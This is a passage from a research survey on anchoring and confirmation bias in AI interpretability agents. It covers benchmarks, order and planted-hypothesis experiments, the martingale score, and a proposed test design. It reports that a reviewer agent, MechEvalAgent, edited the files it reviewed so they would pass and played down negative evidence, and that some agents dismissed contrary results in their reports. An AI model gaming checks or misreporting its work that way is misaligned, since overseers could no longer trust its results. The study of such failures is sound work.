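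A separate language model grades each description by picking which of three input-output examples fits it. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On functions that respond to a concept, it scored 0.56 when it had to find its own starting point. When it was given ten words, two of them relevant, it scored 0.89 whether or not it ran experiments. Poor search was therefore a large part of the problem, and a low score on a known target is not in itself evidence of bias.

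In one of the published transcripts, the agent plainly misread its own data without having a favoured explanation to protect. The function drops steeply around 5.7, and the agent measured 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but it reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving the agent a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking it to find the best match among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder. The grade compares the agent's choice with an expert's on three measures: how strongly the feature responds to the concept relative to other features, how well it separates the concept from similar text, and how much steering with it makes the concept appear in the model's writing. Among ten agents tested on 20 concepts, Kimi K3 had the best overall score, 65.82, against 85.56 for the expert's features. Agents came close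 to the expert on separating text (92.91 against 98.92) but not on steering (31.47 against 57.75).

In the transcripts, agents handle contrary evidence well in some cases and badly in others. When looking for a feature for the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded strongly to sentences about cats. The model then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected the candidate after seeing that it responded to those too. For Portuguese, the same model wrote matched sentences in three languages, then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, measured a strong response of 70.25 to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed it as negligible in its report.

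GLM-5.2's dismissal looks like confirmation bias, but the benchmark can't establish that because nobody controlled which candidate the agent favoured. Final choices also don't show differences in method. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 selected the expert's feature about equally often, but Opus 5 repeatedly wrote new tests for it and Sonnet 5 often passed over it without testing it.

### Changing the order of the evidence

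A developer can check for anchoring by presenting the same results in a different order, which should not affect the agent's conclusion. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reaches the same final state whatever the order of the observations. The language model could end up in different states when the order changed. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, four of the models changed their stated belief more in response to the same item of evidence when it came first, which is consistent with anchoring. If the last item had the most effect, forgetting would be a more likely cause.

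Tests that supply all the evidence as text at the start may underestimate the bias in agents. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, invented questions, such as who directed a fictional symposium, and let ten models search a small collection of documents. The first page of results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received all the relevant documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

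The two conditions also differed in how much text the models saw and whether reading it used up their budget, so searching may not be the whole cause. Still, an order test for an interpretability agent should let the agent choose its own tests. A developer can do this by controlling only the order of the opening examples.

### Planting a first hypothesis

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu compared runs where the user suggested nothing with runs where the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. With the wrong suggestion, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

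Xiao and Yu traced each run step by step to see where it went wrong. Luna's searches became less likely to return any document supporting the right answer (a drop of 55.5 points), so in most runs it retrieved no contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next still found such documents but opened them less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened them as often as before but still lost 15 points. A favoured hypothesis can therefore distort which evidence one model gathers and how another interprets it, and a practice that corrects one problem may not correct the other.

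Luna's searches may have turned out as they did simply because it tended to copy the suggested name into its queries, and a keyword search returns documents that contain that name. An interpretability agent does something similar when it writes its test sentences from its own explanation.

Deference to the user is a more serious complication. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models wrote their own first hypotheses. But those hypotheses also differed in content and were sometimes right, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from deference.

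A planted history also lengthens the agent's context, which can affect its behaviour regardless of the history's content. Xiao and Yu checked for this by planting ten steps of either work on a dead end or irrelevant work of about the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every run without a history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant work and in 23.5% after the dead end, so most of the drop came from the history's content rather than its length. In seven other models, the dead end reduced switching by only 4 to 17 percentage points more than the irrelevant work did.

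Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30. It lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though that model followed the instruction and opened more of the contrary documents. A developer who measured only how often an agent looked at contrary evidence would have recorded MiniMax's result as a success.

### Scoring the choice of tests

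How much an agent learns from the tests it chooses is simple to measure when the possible explanations form a fixed list and the results are clear. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses the formula:

information gained = log₂(N before / N after)

N is the number of explanations that still fit the evidence. A test that cuts N from 12 to 3 gains two bits of information. The gain depends partly on luck, so expected information gain is a fairer measure of the agent's judgement. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) compares the expected gain of each question a model asked with that of the best question on its list.

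By this measure, an agent starting on the "video" feature would score 98% of the maximum if it chose the music video instead of the family tape, and zero if it chose another police video. The evaluator has to set the probabilities, because an overconfident agent's own figures would hide the bias. This measure also avoids the problem with FalsifyBench's count of positive tests, which is that a positive test can be the most informative one available.

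*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) scored ten language models on simulated chemical reactions. Each reaction followed one of 20 known mechanisms, and the agent had five experiments to identify it. After each experiment, a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the data so far, so the agent's main job was to choose the next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did better than a standard optimisation method and experiments spread evenly over the possible conditions. A program that chose experiments by approximate expected information gain did better still.

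Two language models also graded the agents' written reasoning. The weaker agents often kept an accurate list of surviving mechanisms and could explain how they differed, but were less reliable at designing an experiment that used those differences or predicting its result. Ratings by two researchers with chemistry expertise supported the prediction grades more consistently than the design grades. When a program can calculate how informative an experiment is, that calculation is therefore a safer measure than a grader's opinion.

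### The martingale test

Another test needs no correct answers at all. If you expect tomorrow's experiment to raise your belief in an explanation, you already have a reason to believe it more today. A Bayesian's expected change in belief is therefore always zero, a condition known as the martingale property:

E(Δb | b = p) = 0 for every p

Here b is the current belief and Δb is the next change in it. In the "video" example, the agent starts with a 60% belief in A. The music video has a 60% chance of activating the feature, which would raise the belief to 90%, and a 40% chance of not activating it, which would lower the belief to 15%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 60%.

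He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. They collect a model's beliefs on many questions before and after it reasons, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model tends to reinforce its initial beliefs. He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for debates about values.

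These scores are small, but each measures a single step of reasoning, and the effect could add up over many steps. At a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 90% drifts upwards by eight percentage points more per step than one that starts at 10%. On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero produced less accurate forecasts. Asking the models to think critically hardly helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without a special prompt.

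He and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the belief expressed in each step of reasoning. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). The study covered only how models reasoned, not how the models responded to evidence gathered from outside, which is most of what an interpretability agent does.

An agent can be biased and still pass this test. If it ignores every result, its beliefs never change and it gets the ideal score of zero. An agent can also read its evidence correctly and fail because its initial beliefs were too cautious. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to explanations that are right 70% of the time, and 40% to explanations that are right 30% of the time. Good experiments will on average raise the first probability by ten points and lower the second by ten, which gives a large positive score. A developer who knows the right answers can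 check whether the initial beliefs were too cautious.

The test must also track the explanations the agent named at the start, because its confidence in almost all the explanations it ended with will have risen as they won. Takahara and Mizoguchi's ledger records the necessary beliefs, and its most favoured hypotheses all succeeded. If an agent's beliefs are accurate, ten unrelated hypotheses that each start at a probability of 0.8 should all turn out true only about 11% of the time, so a long unbroken run of successes would mean that the opening beliefs were too low or the tests too easy.

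### Review by a second agent

A reviewer can look for faults that none of these numbers measure, such as a conclusion that contradicts the agent's own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability research by rerunning its code. It checks whether the results can be reproduced, whether the conclusions follow from them, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

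They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human reviewers' verdicts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for reviewers that could not run the code. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found and reported 51 more. In one project on the Mary-and-John circuit, an agent had written that its evidence "strongly supports" its explanation, although the circuit it had identified retained −4.2% of the model's original performance.

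MechEvalAgent was itself biased in early runs. It sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, or played down negative evidence. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this, and Bai and colleagues also restricted its access to the files. Only one member of the research team reviewed each project, so it is uncertain how many of the 51 extra failures other experts would accept. MechEvalAgent also recorded a failure if any one of three runs found it, which tends to increase the number of failures recorded.

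Reviewers who know the expected answer can favor it over the answer the evidence supports. Zhang and Li gave language models the original answer key and asked them to grade the runs with reversed evidence. A run that followed the evidence outscored one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. Asking the judges to grade whether the answer followed the data raised this to over 70%. A reviewer of interpretability agents should therefore work without the accepted explanation. Even then, the reviewer can assess only how the agent used the evidence it had, so the review can't replace an experiment that changes the evidence.

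### An experiment for interpretability agents

The following design combines a planted hypothesis with known and reversible answers. It starts with 170 pairs of rival rules, such as "responds to the word 'video'" and "responds to recorded evidence". Both rules in a pair fit the same few opening examples, and a coin toss decides which one the feature follows. A program simulates the feature by giving high activations to sentences that fit the chosen rule and low activations to the rest. It errs in one case out of ten to imitate the effect of odd wording.

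Each agent starts with a note in its own record of the work. In one condition the note gives the true rule as the agent's first hypothesis, in another it gives the false rule, and in a third it contains neutral text of the same length. In a smaller set of runs, the same hypothesis appears as a user's suggestion, to measure deference to the user separately.

The note may reasonably influence the agent a little, but not for long. Suppose it made the false rule seem four times as probable as the true one. After three independent tests that each favoured the true rule by 9 to 1, the odds would still be about 180 to 1 in its favour. The budget should allow many more than three tests.

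Three versions of the agent work on every target under each condition:

- the ordinary loop with its usual budget;
- the ordinary loop with a larger budget;
- the loop with the practice under study, such as written predictions or a blind description, and the same larger budget.

The budget covers the tokens the language model uses and the tests it runs on the target. If the ordinary agent stops early, the program uses the rest of the larger budget for new runs and keeps the explanation that best predicts results that none of the runs had access to. Without this comparison, any practice that makes an agent work longer could appear to reduce bias.

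The main measure is whether the agent's final explanation matches the true rule. A grader decides whether each explanation matches one rule, the other or neither, without knowing which rule is true or which one the note named. Other measures help show where the agent went wrong.

| Measure | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Expected information of each test, as a share of the best available | Choosing tests that the favoured rule is bound to pass |
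| Readings of the same borderline activation by agents with opposite notes | Reading unclear results as support |
| Change in stated odds after a contrary result, compared with Bayes' rule | Keeping a belief against the evidence |
| How often agents stop after a supporting result and after an equally strong contrary one | Stopping early because the result was welcome |
| Share of wrong answers that match the planted rule | Anchoring |

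The test also needs separate controls for recall. Some agents should see only the opening examples and run no tests. If they name the true rule more than about half the time, they can identify it without testing. The developer should also rerun a quarter of the targets with the other rule of the pair in force and everything else unchanged. An agent that uses its evidence will change its answer to match. A program is easier to explain than a real network, so the developer should also include networks trained to follow such rules, like the classifiers with known dependencies that SAIA's developers built.

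Suppose the ordinary agent succeeds 60% of the time with a neutral note and 45% with a false hypothesis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, with a two-sided significance level of 5%, each condition needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170 runs

The design uses 170 different pairs of rules because the runs have to be independent. Running ten pairs 17 times each would mostly measure how the agent does on those ten. Three notes and three versions of the agent make nine conditions, or 1,530 runs. At $3 a run, the price of ten rounds of SAIA, the experiment would cost about $4,600. The developer would have to repeat it for each language model because models respond so differently to the same instruction.

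### Reading the results

These invented success rates illustrate the main possibilities.

| Agent | True hypothesis | False hypothesis | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, usual budget | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Ordinary loop, larger budget | 76% | 52% | 67% |
| With a practice that reduces anchoring | 75% | 67% | 69% |
| With a practice that only adds computation | 76% | 52% | 67% |
| With a practice that overcorrects | 58% | 60% | 62% |

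The ordinary agent shows anchoring if a planted false hypothesis lowers its success and the additional wrong answers match that hypothesis. If those extra errors are scattered among other explanations, the hypothesis has confused or distracted the agent instead.

A practice counters anchoring if it narrows the accuracy gap between starting from a false hypothesis and starting from a neutral note, compared with the ordinary loop on the same larger budget, and does little harm when the first hypothesis is true. In the table, the gap falls from 15 points to 2. If the practice beats the ordinary loop on its usual budget but only matches it on the larger one, the benefit comes from extra computation. If it raises all three columns by the same amount, it makes the agent more accurate but no less anchored. An overcorrecting practice also closes the gap, but by making the agent abandon correct explanations.

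Measuring a change in the gap takes more data than comparing two success rates, because it involves four uncertain numbers instead of two. Detecting a 15-point change would take about 340 runs per condition. With 170, the developer can tell whether the practice helps agents that start with a false hypothesis, but may be unable to tell whether it helps them more than other agents. A comparison between two conditions also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it could find no difference when there is a real one.
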